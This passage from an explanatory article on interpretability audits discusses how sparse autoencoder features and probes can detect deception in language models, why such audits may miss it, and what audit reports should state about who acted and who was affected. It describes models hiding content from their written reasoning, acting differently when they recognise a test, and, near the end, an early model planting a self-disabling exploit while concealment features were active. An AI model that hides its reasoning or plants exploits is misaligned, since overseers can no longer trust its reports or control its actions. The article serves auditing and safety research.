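Role-specific features may also be more common than they appear in audits, since SAEs have learned some from simple sentences without being specifically trained to do so. If a dictionary lacks a feature for the role an auditor needs, the auditor can train a probe on role-swapped pairs instead. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that probes are a simple and boring technique that actually works.

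These are good reasons not to worry much about roles when features only provide leads. They are less convincing when features are supposed to check the transcript independently. An auditor who uses a feature to detect concealment but identifies the victim from the transcript is relying, for the victim's identity, entirely on text that the model may have written to mislead.

Models' written reasoning may also become less informative. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models do this without instructions.

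### One imperfect method among several

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Otherwise, developers can discover jailbreaks only by testing. Nanda once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but argues against this in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025). Nanda suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability, and doubts that either interpretability or tests of behaviour will reach it for AI far more capable than people.

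One of Nanda's reasons is that proving a negative is hard. Auditors who find no sign of deception can't easily tell whether they have missed it, or how much of the model they would have to understand to be sure. In the comments, one reader suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could avoid this problem by running only the part they understood, which would leave out any deception hidden in the rest.

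Another reader answered that even the best explanations had covered only about 20 to 50% of the small parts of a model they were meant to explain. Nanda added that an SAE's reconstruction can carry information that its labels don't describe, for example in the exact strengths of the features. That information could include roles. Two events might then activate the same labelled features at slightly different strengths, and the reconstructed model would preserve the roles without the auditor who runs it knowing they were there.

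A third reader gave a good reason to put more trust in a model's internals. Developers work hard to make chatbots sound friendly and harmless, which could make chatbots' words less reliable than those of the model organisms in published audits. Internal evidence might then be more faithful by comparison. Nanda agreed in principle, and also allowed that large numbers of AI researchers could change what is possible, for instance by inspecting every feature in detail. That would make it much easier to look for role-specific features, but it would not show that everything important is a feature.

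Nanda concludes that developers should combine several imperfect methods, including interpretability. On this view, missing roles are a modest problem, because a feature audit would not be highly reliable even with a perfect record of who did what. However, combining methods helps most when they fail in different ways, and auditors who rely on the transcript to assign roles to features will get those roles wrong whenever the transcript is wrong about them.

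Nanda's team now prefers research it can test on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a safety goal. A good proxy task would be to distinguish an assistant that deceives its user from one that is deceived by its user.

### What an audit report should state about roles

For each finding, auditors should state who acted and who was affected, or say that they could not establish this. They should also give the evidence for each role separately, so that readers can tell which parts came from the model's internals. For example, an auditor may infer who acted from where a feature activates in the transcript, and who was affected from a verbaliser's description.

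If a detector contributed to the finding, the report should state which roles its test set covered. A single accuracy figure for "deception" could hide the fact that the detector works well on stories about fraud but badly on the assistant's own lies. Auditors should therefore report how many cases the detector catches and how many false alarms it raises for each role, including cases where the user deceives the assistant.

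Auditors who claim that something is absent should report which transcripts, layers and tokens they examined, and what happened when they planted known cases or read a random sample of unflagged transcripts. If the evidence comes from tests, they should also report how often the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested, and whether its behaviour changed when researchers suppressed that recognition.

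Auditors should also distinguish how the model represented the roles from what the roles actually were. If a model represented its target as simulated but the target was a real person, the report should state both.

For the self-disabling exploit that an early version of Mythos Preview planted, a statement like this would be enough: "Features for concealment were active as the model wrote the line that triggered the exploit. The transcript shows that the model wrote that line. We do not know who the model was trying to hide the change from."
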